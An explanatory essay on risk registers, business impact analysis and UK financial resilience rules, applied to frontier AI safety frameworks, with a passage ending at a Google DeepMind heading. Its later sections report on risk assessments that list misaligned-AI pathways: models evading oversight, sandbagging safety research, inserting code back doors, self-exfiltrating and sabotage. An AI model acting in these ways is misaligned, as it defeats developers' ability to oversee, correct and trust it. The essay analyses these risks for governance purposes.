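# What business continuity and impact analysis can teach frontier AI risk registers

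## What are risk registers, business impact analyses and frontier safety frameworks?

A risk register is a table of the risks an organisation has identified, with a rating, controls, an owner and a review date for each. Hospitals, banks, ministries and software companies keep them, and most of the risks they list are everyday ones. Business continuity is the related practice of keeping an organisation's essential activities going through a disruption of any cause, or restoring them in time. It relies on the business impact analysis (BIA), a study of how the harm from losing an activity grows over time. Frontier safety frameworks are much newer. In these published policies, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, set out how they assess and limit severe risks from those models.

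### One row of a risk register

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the risk register at length and uses a short definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines it as a "record of information about identified risks". Here is a single row for an invented company that runs its own data centre, with the columns listed vertically to fit the page.

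| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | An ageing backup battery overheats |
| Event | Fire in the server hall |
| Consequence | Customer services go offline for up to two weeks; the company loses recent records |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5 |
| Impact | 5 out of 5 |
| Score | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Control | Battery replacement on a fixed schedule; gas fire suppression; a live copy of the data at a second site |
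| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Residual risk | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Review date | 1 June 2027 |

The first three entries form a sequence in which a battery overheats, the server hall burns and customers lose their service. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a guideline which practitioners usually cite as ISO 31000, separately defines the source of a risk, the event and the consequence, and notes that one event can have several causes. This matters because a careless welder could burn down the same hall, and a register built row by row from causes will contain only the causes that somebody thought of. NIST combines all three parts into one "risk description". In its example, which also involves a data centre, builders cut an unprotected fibre-optic cable, the centre loses its connection and the finance systems go down.

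Then come the ratings. ISO keeps the word "likelihood" deliberately broad, so that a measured frequency counts and so does a person's opinion, in numbers or in ordinary words. The 3 in this row might rest on decades of insurance data about battery fires, or on a show of hands in a meeting. The cell looks the same either way. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the score, which NIST calls "exposure", and managers use it to rank the rows and decide which deserve money first. (The multiplication has faults of its own, and they are worst for rare and extreme events.)

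The last step is to adjust the scores for the company's controls. Replacing batteries on schedule makes a fire less likely, so the 3 drops to a 2. Fire suppression and the second site make a fire less damaging, so the 5 drops to a 3. Multiplying the new scores gives 6, the residual risk, which is the risk the company thinks remains with its controls in place. That 6 depends partly on the gas system working during a fire, and ISO cautions that controls may not always have their intended effect.

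Real registers vary a good deal. NIST's template has twelve columns, including one for the cost of the response. It has no column for residual risk, which NIST treats as an optional addition, or for the date of the next assessment, which goes in a longer "risk detail record" for each row.

### The ISO 31000 sequence

ISO 31000 has organisations identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies, explains what each step involves. Identification produces a list of risks. Analysis estimates how likely each one is and what its consequences would be. Evaluation compares the result with the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take. The organisation then treats the risk by dropping the activity, making the event less likely, reducing the consequences, sharing the loss through a contract, or knowingly accepting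 the risk. In practice, organisations repeat these steps many times. ISO 31000 is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified for following it. The 2018 edition remains current, though the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry for *Risk management* lists a committee draft of a revision from January 2026.

Continuity planning comes late in this sequence. The UK government puts it under risk treatment, as one of the arrangements to have ready in case a risk occurs.

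### Business continuity starts from the loss

A continuity planner starts by asking what the organisation cannot do without, and for how long, whereas a risk register starts with what might happen and how likely it is. At the company with the data centre, she would start with the service rather than the battery. She would ask what happens if customers cannot use it for an hour, a day or a week, and at what point the harm becomes more than the company can accept. The answer hardly depends on whether fire, flood or ransomware caused the outage, so much of the resulting plan will also work for causes that nobody wrote down. NIST gives a limit of this type under "risk tolerance": email must not be down for more than five minutes during core hours. That rule specifies an activity and a length of time, but no cause or probability. Likelihood still matters to a continuity planner, for instance in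 deciding whether a second site is worth its price, but she can do much of her work before she needs it.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy document, usually a few dozen pages long, whose name varies by company. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes them all as corporate policies that outline how a company manages risk and justify why those practices keep the risk acceptable.

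Most frontier safety frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections in place before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a guide from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this as an "if-then" structure that suits risks that have not yet materialised. Unlike the fire row, a threshold describes what a model can do, so a developer can check whether a model has crossed it without first estimating the probability of an attack.

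Frontier safety frameworks cover a small number of very large harms. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tabulates the threats in twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies except Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons. Ten cover cyberattack in general terms, and Cohere's covers malware.

Loss of control is a less settled category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* usefully defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Only two of the twelve policies in METR's table, those of Naver and xAI, list it under that name. Several others address it under related headings such as "misalignment", "autonomous replication" or the automation of AI research itself. The term has since spread. Anthropic's compliance framework, published in December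 2025, lists it together with sabotage by AI systems, and OpenAI's framework, from May 2026, has it as one of four risk categories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a minority of frameworks also cover other risks, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation.

Why these harms and not, say, biased hiring software? The Frontier Model Forum gives four tests:

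- The model must add to the danger that existing tools already pose.
- The harm must be severe and widespread, which the Forum takes to mean serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- There must be a credible path to the harm, even an unlikely one.
- The harm could arrive at once, or be irreversible after it starts, so that developers may have no time to react.

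The last test is about time and would be familiar to a continuity planner. The Forum uses it to decide which risks belong in a framework, but this does not mean that developers go on to measure that time.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. The UK government took up the idea in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper for the AI safety summit it hosted that November. The paper described "responsible capability scaling", in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if the protections were not ready. OpenAI told the same summit that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI released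 a first version before the end of the year.

The practice of publishing frontier safety frameworks spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies.

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but they are no longer voluntary for the largest developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, a developer can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

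### Does anyone publish an "AI risk register"?

People use the phrase "AI risk register" loosely. Aona AI's *AI Risk Register Template*, a vendor's form for companies that use AI products, comes filled in with 30 risks, such as data leakage and staff using unapproved tools. It is a sensible risk register in the ordinary sense, but it has little to do with whether a new model could help someone start a pandemic.

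No frontier developer appears to publish a document called a risk register. None of the twelve policies on METR's list has the term in its title. The closest titles are NVIDIA's "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" and xAI's "Risk Management Framework". OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the Californian and European rules, but the term does not appear in it.

The nearest public equivalents pair a framework, which contains the rules, with a separate report on how a particular model or set of models measured up. OpenAI calls its report a Safety and Security Model Report and decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, much like a review date. When OpenAI (2026) released the newer document, it explained that the older Preparedness Framework stays in force alongside it. Anthropic introduced recurring Risk Reports with version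 3.0 of its policy, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports*.

Other columns are harder to match. The fire row has a named owner, but when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether they provide for an executive in charge of risk, the median score was 0%. This may have improved somewhat since, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

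The companies very probably keep internal risk registers, at least for information security. OpenAI reports that it is certified under ISO 27001, a security standard that requires a documented risk assessment. But outsiders cannot see these registers, so they cannot tell whether loss of control is listed, what score it has or who is responsible for it. Any comparison with business continuity has to rely on the public documents.

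The ordinary register may not transfer well to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that developers' emerging safety practices do not fully fit the established process and may even undermine it. The likelihood column is especially hard to fill in. Nuclear engineers can often draw on records of how frequently a component fails, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that numerical ones often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data.

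A frontier developer could still fill in that column, multiply, and rank its risks as the data-centre company ranks its fire risk. Or it could start as a continuity planner does, by asking what would be lost and how quickly the loss would become permanent. Which approach produces a better register for extreme AI risks, and how much of a method designed for restoring services still applies when the harm might be irreversible?

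## How does a business impact analysis work, and how does it feed a risk register?

In a business impact analysis, planners estimate how harm would grow during an outage and use those estimates to set a deadline for restoring each activity. They then check whether everything the activity relies on could be restored in time.

ISO 22301 is the international standard for business continuity, and organisations can be certified against it. The British edition, BSI's *Security and resilience* (2019), has identical text and covers the requirements for a BIA in about half a page. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a guideline that practitioners cite as ISO/TS 22317, gives fuller instructions, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2025. The equivalent for US government computer systems is NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, by Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010).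 The Business Continuity Institute (BCI), a professional body, has its own handbook, *Good Practice Guidelines (GPG) 7.0 edition*, which it now reviews every year. ISO 22301 is also due to change, and the comment period on a draft third edition closed in May 2026, according to the catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *Security and resilience*.

The documents differ in vocabulary and agree on most of the method.

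### Setting the deadlines

A hypothetical bank might analyze one of its services, sending customers' payments. It would first decide what kinds of harm count, such as lost money, broken laws or damage to its reputation, and then estimate how the harm would grow.

| Time since payments stopped | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Customers complain and try again later |
| 8 hours | Some wages and bills arrive late; the call centre cannot keep up |
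| 24 hours | House purchases fall through; small firms cannot pay suppliers; regulators step in |
| 3 days | Large numbers of customers move to other banks for good |

The managers decide that they could accept the harm at 8 hours but not at 24. That makes 24 hours the maximum tolerable period of disruption, the time after which the harm from a lost activity becomes unacceptable. This limit is a judgement, and another bank might reasonably choose 12 hours or 36.

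It helps to describe harm in concrete terms, because a reader can dispute "over 500 complaints" more easily than "impact: 3". NIST's contingency guide includes a sample analysis with invented figures. The office in the sample can go 72 hours without processing invoices, by which time the outage affects more than 1,000 staff. It can go only 36 hours without answering enquiries, because by then over 500 customers have complained.

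The bank next sets a recovery time objective, the deadline for restoring the activity. This must be shorter than the maximum tolerable period because the bank also needs time to clear the work that piles up during an outage. Suppose that after 8 hours without payments, it would need another 10 hours to clear the queue. If it counts the disruption as over only when the queue is empty, an 8-hour objective would return it to normal at hour 18, 6 hours before the maximum tolerable period ends, so it chooses 8 hours.

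ISO 22301 asks for only a minimum acceptable capacity by then, so the bank might aim to be processing wages and house purchases at hour 8 and leave everything else until later. A separate limit on lost data, the recovery point objective, sets how old the most recent usable copy may be. An office might cope with losing a day of draft documents, but a bank that loses an hour of payments no longer knows who has paid whom.

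### Finding the dependencies

The bank now lists what the payment service needs to run: the payment software, a database, a link to the national payment network, trained staff, and the login system that checks who is asking to move money. It then asks how long each would take to restore.

The login system takes 12 hours.

The payment service therefore cannot meet its 8-hour objective if the login system goes down, however quickly its own engineers work. Comparing the login system's 12 hours with the payment service's 8 is enough to find this gap, so nobody needs to estimate the probability of a login failure. The cause also matters little, because the payment team would have to wait for the login system whether a bad software update or a burst pipe brought it down.

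A 12-hour outage would exceed the 24 hours of disruption the bank can tolerate, because the queue keeps growing during the outage and takes time to clear afterwards. If the queue from an 8-hour outage takes 10 hours to clear, the queue from a 12-hour outage takes about 15, assuming it grows steadily. The bank would be back to normal at about hour 27, three hours past its limit.

A bank could easily miss this if a different team runs the login system and set its recovery time with other users in mind. Twelve hours may be fine for staff ordering lunch from the canteen, for example. The NIST report *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the rule that an asset inherits the priority of the functions it supports. Its example is a network router, which matters a great deal if a vital sales website depends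 on it. By the same rule, the login system inherits the payment service's 8-hour deadline.

ISO 22301 also covers dependencies outside the organisation, including partners and suppliers. ISOQAR, which certifies organisations against the standard, points out in its *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025) that a dependency is in scope even if nobody listed it. This is sensible but hard to comply with, because nobody will check a dependency that isn't listed.

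### Fallbacks, exercises and revision

The bank can close the gap by restoring the login system faster, finding a way to make urgent payments without it, or admitting that 8 hours was unrealistic and changing the rest of the plan. If it can neither meet the objective yet nor extend the tolerable limit, NIST's contingency guide directs it to record the shortfall and a dated plan for fixing it.

Faster recovery usually costs more. For computer systems, NIST describes a range of standby sites:

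- A cold site has space, power and network connections, but no computers.
- A warm site has some of the equipment.
- A hot site has all of it, along with support staff.
- A mirrored site is a full duplicate that receives the same data in real time.

A standby site can also fail in ways a brief register entry would not reveal. NIST warns that a commercial provider may rent the same site to several customers, and that the site will not have room for everyone if one disaster hits enough of them at once. The site also needs to be somewhere a flood or power cut at the main site is unlikely to reach.

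The bank then has to test the plan. ISO 22301 requires exercises at planned intervals and after significant changes, with a written report and follow-up actions. ISOQAR doubts that anyone can call a plan reliable before an exercise. The 12 hours in the example is only an engineer's estimate, and actually rebuilding the login system from backups might take 20. The BIA needs regular revision for the same reason. ISO's guideline suggests repeating it every year or so, and whenever the organisation changes significantly.

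### Where cause and likelihood come back in

So far the bank's planner has not needed a complete list of threats or any probabilities, which are often little better than guesses for rare events.

Practitioners seem to be moving further in this direction. Rowe's *Continuity and Resilience Report 2025*, a trade-press account of a BCI survey, reports that most organisations are shifting towards "incident-agnostic" planning, which prepares for effects rather than causes. The consultancy Protiviti's *Guide to Business Continuity & Resilience* similarly describes response playbooks that do not depend on the scenario.

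Planning by effect works only if the planner has thought of the right effects, including the loss of many things at once for a long time. A second office is useful after a fire, but it doesn't help in a pandemic, which keeps people away from both offices for months.

Likelihood becomes relevant again when the organisation assesses risk. ISO 22301 requires organisations to identify the risks of disruption to their prioritised activities and the resources those activities need, analyse and evaluate those risks, and decide which ones to treat. It refers them to ISO 31000 for the method. The BIA has already narrowed the scope, so the assessors can ask what could disable the login system rather than what could go wrong anywhere in the bank.

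This order is conventional, but a note in ISO 22301 lets each organisation decide whether to do the BIA or the risk assessment first, so a company could start from a list of threats and still comply fully. ISO's guideline more firmly recommends that the organisation finish a round of BIA before it selects its fallbacks.

Likelihood also affects how much the bank should spend on recovery. NIST's contingency guide has a chart with two curves. One shows the cost of a disruption, which rises the longer it lasts, and the other shows the cost of recovery arrangements, which falls as the deadline gets longer. The guide treats the point where they cross as the best deadline. The chart is a useful illustration of the trade-off, but the total cost is lowest where one more hour of delay would add as much to the losses as it saves on recovery, and the curves need not cross there. More importantly, the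 bank pays for a standby system every year but suffers the outage only in some years, so it needs a probability to decide whether the system is worth buying. If a standby login system costs £2 million a year and would save £10 million per outage, it pays for itself only if such outages happen more than once every five years.

It could also decide not to rely on expected loss, on the grounds that some harms are unacceptable at any plausible frequency. Setting a maximum tolerable period already implies a similar judgment.

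### How the BIA feeds the risk register

Quinn and colleagues want the BIA to supply the impact values in an organisation's cybersecurity risk register, so that whoever fills in the "exposure" column does not have to make up a number. Their report, NIST IR 8286D, belongs to the same series as the risk register template with that column.

Executives first identify the products and processes that the organisation cannot do without, and the assets these depend on. Senior leaders set out how much risk they will accept for those assets, and managers turn this into more specific limits. The person responsible for each system then assesses how far it supports an essential function and what its loss would do, and records the answer in a "BIA register", which is separate from the risk register. Risk managers use that record to write the risk descriptions and fill in the impact column of the risk register.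 Executives then review the combined risks from across the organisation and adjust their limits if necessary, and the process repeats.

Quinn and colleagues also widen the meaning of loss. A traditional BIA is about availability (whether a system is working). They add confidentiality (whether secrets stay secret) and integrity (whether data is correct). If thieves copy the login system's password file, or quietly change its records so that they can log in as somebody else, the system may keep running throughout. A BIA that measured only hours of outage would put the harm at zero. Many real attacks combine kinds of loss, as when criminals lock a company's files and also threaten to publish them.

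The BIA identifies the possible effects of a disruption, and risk analysis later estimates how probable they are. Analysts should assume the disruption comes at a bad moment, such as a shop's website failing on the busiest day of the year. They should also consider partial losses, because a system that keeps running badly can do harm for longer than one that stops.

In the case of the bank's login system, the division of labour looks like this:

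| Part of the register row | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Consequence | The BIA: payments stop, and the harm becomes unacceptable after 24 hours |
| Impact | The BIA, using a scale that the whole bank shares |
| Cause | Risk assessment: a bad update, an attack, a flood |
| Likelihood | Risk analysis, using records, simulation or expert opinion |
| Score | Likelihood and impact together |

This is better than choosing an impact score in a meeting, because a reader can trace the 5 back to a service, a time and a description of the harm. However, it doesn't improve the likelihood score, and the final score is only as reliable as the weaker of the two numbers.

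The transfer also loses information, because the BIA describes harm at several points in time and an impact column normally holds one value. Suppose two of the bank's services both end up with an impact of 5, but one reaches that level in an hour and the other in two weeks. They look identical in the register, even though the bank would have time to improvise a response for the slow one and would need everything ready in advance for the fast one. Anyone using this method for frontier AI, where some harms may quickly become irreversible, would want a separate column for the time it takes to reach that impact.

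### Whose harm counts?

Quinn and colleagues sort impacts by whether they affect the organisation's mission, finances or reputation. In this scheme, as in many ordinary BIAs, customers matter largely because they might leave, sue or complain. A bank that expects to lose few customers or lawsuits could therefore decide that it can tolerate quite a long outage.

British financial regulators found this inadequate. In July 2018, three months after a failed computer migration locked TSB's customers out of their accounts, the regulators published a joint discussion paper on operational resilience. Final rules followed in March 2021 from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The Bank made parallel rules for clearing houses and other financial infrastructure.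 The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to show that they could meet them.

Under these rules, a firm must identify its important business services. These are services that it provides to outsiders and whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger markets or the firm. A payroll system for the firm's own staff would not normally count. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it may allow and must include a length of time. It then maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that the service depends on, much as in a BIA.

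In its policy statement *Building operational resilience* (2021), the FCA distinguishes intolerable harm from inconvenience partly by whether consumers can easily recover. They may not be able to if, for instance, the firm cannot put them back in the right financial position afterwards.

This can change the numbers a good deal. The invented bank chose 24 hours mainly by thinking about regulators, lost business and its reputation. Suppose it now considers a customer with no savings whose wages have not arrived, and decides it can allow at most 12 hours. The login system alone would take all 12 hours to restore, before anyone had started on the queue. The technology and the chance of a failure have not changed, but a gap that the managers might have accepted now puts the bank in breach of its tolerance.

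The PRA considers different harms, to the firm's own soundness and to the stability of the financial system, so a bank supervised by both regulators may have two tolerances for one service. For example, a payment failure might hurt individual customers within hours but take days to threaten other banks.

A firm sets an impact tolerance by assuming that the disruption has already happened. The PRA contrasts this with risk appetite, the statement of how much risk a firm will accept, which usually takes likelihood into account. A bank therefore cannot meet its tolerance by arguing that the login system rarely fails.

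Firms then have to test whether they could stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as corrupted data, the loss of a key supplier or the absence of essential staff. Likelihood matters only when the firm decides whether a scenario is plausible enough to test. The regulators accept that some events, such as a prolonged loss of national power supplies, could push a firm past its tolerance. This is reasonable for a bank, but it also means that the most extreme events can be left out because somebody judged them implausible, and that judgement may be no better than the likelihood score it replaced.

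The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, takes a similar approach. It explicitly requires firms to conduct a BIA that covers their dependence on outside suppliers, and to consider the effect on market efficiency when they set recovery times.

### Is the BIA worth doing?

Some continuity professionals think the BIA is largely a waste of time. The best-known critics are David Lindstedt and Mark Armour, who set out their alternative in *Adaptive Business Continuity* (2017). One of the principles in their movement's manifesto is to omit both the risk assessment and the BIA.

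The critics object partly to the effort. A full BIA in a large organisation requires questionnaires, interviews and workshops in every department, and it can take months. By the time managers sign it off, some of it is out of date, and the organisation is not yet any better at recovering from a disruption. The critics would rather use those months to run exercises and build up the staff, equipment and skills needed for recovery.

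They also doubt the numbers, because a department head who is asked how long the organisation could survive without her department has an obvious reason to give a short answer. ISO's guideline acknowledges that some people commonly overstate their requirements and others understate them, and it claims only that its method can reduce the problem.

The most interesting objection, from Lindstedt and Armour, is that the right order for restoring services depends on the situation after the disaster, which nobody can know beforehand. Payroll can wait two weeks if a fire happens just after payday, but hardly at all if it happens the day before. A fixed recovery time objective does not reflect this difference. Defenders can reply that analysts should plan for the worst day, as Quinn and colleagues advise. But if every department assumes its own worst day, everything is rated urgent and the ranking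 is not much use.

Traditional and adaptive planners agree about cause and effect more than their argument suggests. Another adaptive principle is "Prepare for effects, not causes", which a traditional planner could accept without changing anything she does. They disagree about whether it is worth writing down the effects in advance, with a number of hours for each.

The best argument for the BIA is probably the dependency map. The bank's payment and login teams each understood their own work, but the problem was in how their systems connected. Exercises could have found it too, but only if somebody had thought to switch off the login system during one. The BIA's defenders can also accept some imprecision. Quinn and colleagues say that consistency usually matters more than exactness, since an organisation can correct a rough figure in the next round. In finance the argument is partly settled,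 because regulators require the mapping and the time limits.

There is little evidence that organisations with a BIA recover faster. Quinn and colleagues say the BIA is widely recognised as a "proven method" for continuity planning, but they cite no study that tested it. The BCI's survey findings cover what practitioners do, not whether it works. There appear to be no controlled comparisons, and simply comparing companies with and without BIAs would be misleading, because companies that do careful BIAs probably also spend more on backups and hold more exercises.

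Organisations could collect better evidence without much difficulty. Protiviti recommends that they compare predicted and actual impacts after a disruption such as the Covid-19 pandemic, and correct their tolerances. If many of them published the results, researchers could tell how accurate BIAs are and which parts go wrong. For now, the case for BIAs rests mostly on reasoning like that in the bank example, which supports mapping dependencies more strongly than it supports any particular tolerance in hours.

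## How do frontier AI developers record and rate their risks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rate their models mainly by what the models can do. They then argue, mostly in qualitative terms, that their safeguards leave an acceptable amount of risk. European rules also call for estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the companies publish few numbers for either.

### Anthropic's thresholds

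Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, still has capability thresholds. There are four:

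- Known chemical and biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model can stand in for scarce world-class specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop something with consequences like those of Covid-19 or worse.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: an AI system has enough access, autonomy and skill at subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage, and so irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.
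- Automated research: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed (or Anthropic expects it to), plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Only the threshold for automated research is explained with much arithmetic. If more computing power and better methods together make a normal year's progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The other thresholds depend on words like "significantly" and "plausible", which leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them.

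Next to each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, which may well be true. Under the 2023 policy, a developer without the right safeguards had to stop, whereas crossing a threshold now mostly raises the standard of argument that Anthropic thinks a developer should provide. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

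Anthropic assesses its risks in a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must cover "remaining absolute risk", known in risk registers as residual risk. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors. If the report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve it.

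### The August 2026 Risk Report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's internal reasoning is working towards something a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The misalignment section is the most formal. Anthropic divides its argument into eight numbered claims and gives an estimate in words in most of the headings.

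| Claim | What it covers | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they can deliberately get around oversight | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | Low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment exists across many situations, and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular situations | Low |
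| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from widespread, unnoticed misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough threats | Yes ("sufficient") |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, called the threat "sabotage" and gave its opening claims topic headings such as "Prior expectations". The new August headings at least let readers see what Anthropic believes and disagree with a particular line.

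The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the reasoning that connects the claims. Anthropic splits naturally emerging misalignment into three types: known, unnoticed and widespread, and unnoticed and situation-specific. For each type it multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then adds up the results. This is very close to how the data-centre company scored its fire risk. Anthropic improves on that method by making the effect of the controls a separate factor, but it fills in the formula with words.

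Risk ratings given in words are hard to combine into an expected loss. Anthropic, for example, considers widespread, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to handle it. Suppose "somewhat likely" means the safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, and the full harm would be a million deaths. The expected loss is then 20,000 lives if "very unlikely" means 1 in 20, but 400 if it means 1 in 1,000. Both are reasonable readings of "very unlikely", yet few people would call an expected loss of 20,000 lives a low risk.

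Adding up the results has a similar problem. Anthropic judged that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. thezvi points out that Claim 8 rates one component "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic might reply that claim headings and the overall rating use "low" on different scales, but nobody outside the company can tell without a strict definition of either.

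The claims also depend on one another. Claim 3 rests on four supporting arguments. Anthropic rates the misalignment they address as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and as "very unlikely" when the arguments are combined. That is fair if the arguments can fail separately. If each would miss serious misalignment a quarter of the time, four independent arguments would all miss it 1 time in 256. But Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, because a model that can hide its behaviour could undermine several of them at once. If there is a 5% chance of that, and it would defeat all four arguments, they would all miss the misalignment at least 1 time in 20.

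A continuity planner would probably question Claim 7 first. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, one that hides back doors in code, and one that copies itself to outside computers. The analysis excludes honest mistakes. thezvi objects that recent failures at OpenAI, which led up to a hack of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, corrupted part of a training pipeline largely by accident. Whether a model ruins a safety experiment through malice or carelessness makes little difference to the impact, because the developer loses the same evidence.

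Anthropic raised the misalignment rating in its report from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Cyberattack is not one of the report's main threat models, so the incidents changed the rating for misalignment instead. METR later published a review of the misalignment section.

The other ratings have less structure behind them. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but is less confident in it, because models now score too well on its best task-based tests for the tests to be informative, as a security blogger explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's staff could not agree on a figure for how likely disaster would be if AI did automate research, and wrote only that very large impacts were "at least plausible". The low rating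 therefore seems to depend on models not yet being capable enough to automate research, and it could change quickly.

Anthropic now says its February rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons should have been "low" instead of "very low". It discovered that its filters against bioweapons help had not been running on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. There were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Residual risk is always estimated on the assumption that the controls are working, but one of them was off for these contractors.

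### OpenAI's two frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. The framework applies these levels to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

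OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets a much lower threshold, counting a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the newer threshold but fall well below the Preparedness Framework's.

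The governance framework sets out three tiers each for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. For chemical and biological weapons, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to the right equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI measures Tier 2 help against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is sensible because each new model would look harmless if compared only with the last one.

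OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful for that risk than testing beforehand. It is also still learning how to measure loss of control, and describes most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory, although it already estimates a probability for it.

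To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI tests the model, determines which tier it has reached, and considers whether the safeguards are sufficient for the scale and probability of the remaining harm. It treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's ability because users may later find ways to make the model perform better. OpenAI may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable, it records why, along with any foreseeable changes that could invalidate that reasoning. Otherwise, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

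That procedure is reasonable, and it includes a list of conditions that would undo the decision, which many ordinary registers lack. But OpenAI does not publish the probability that would make a risk unacceptable, so two careful people could follow every step and reach opposite decisions.

### Google DeepMind's framework

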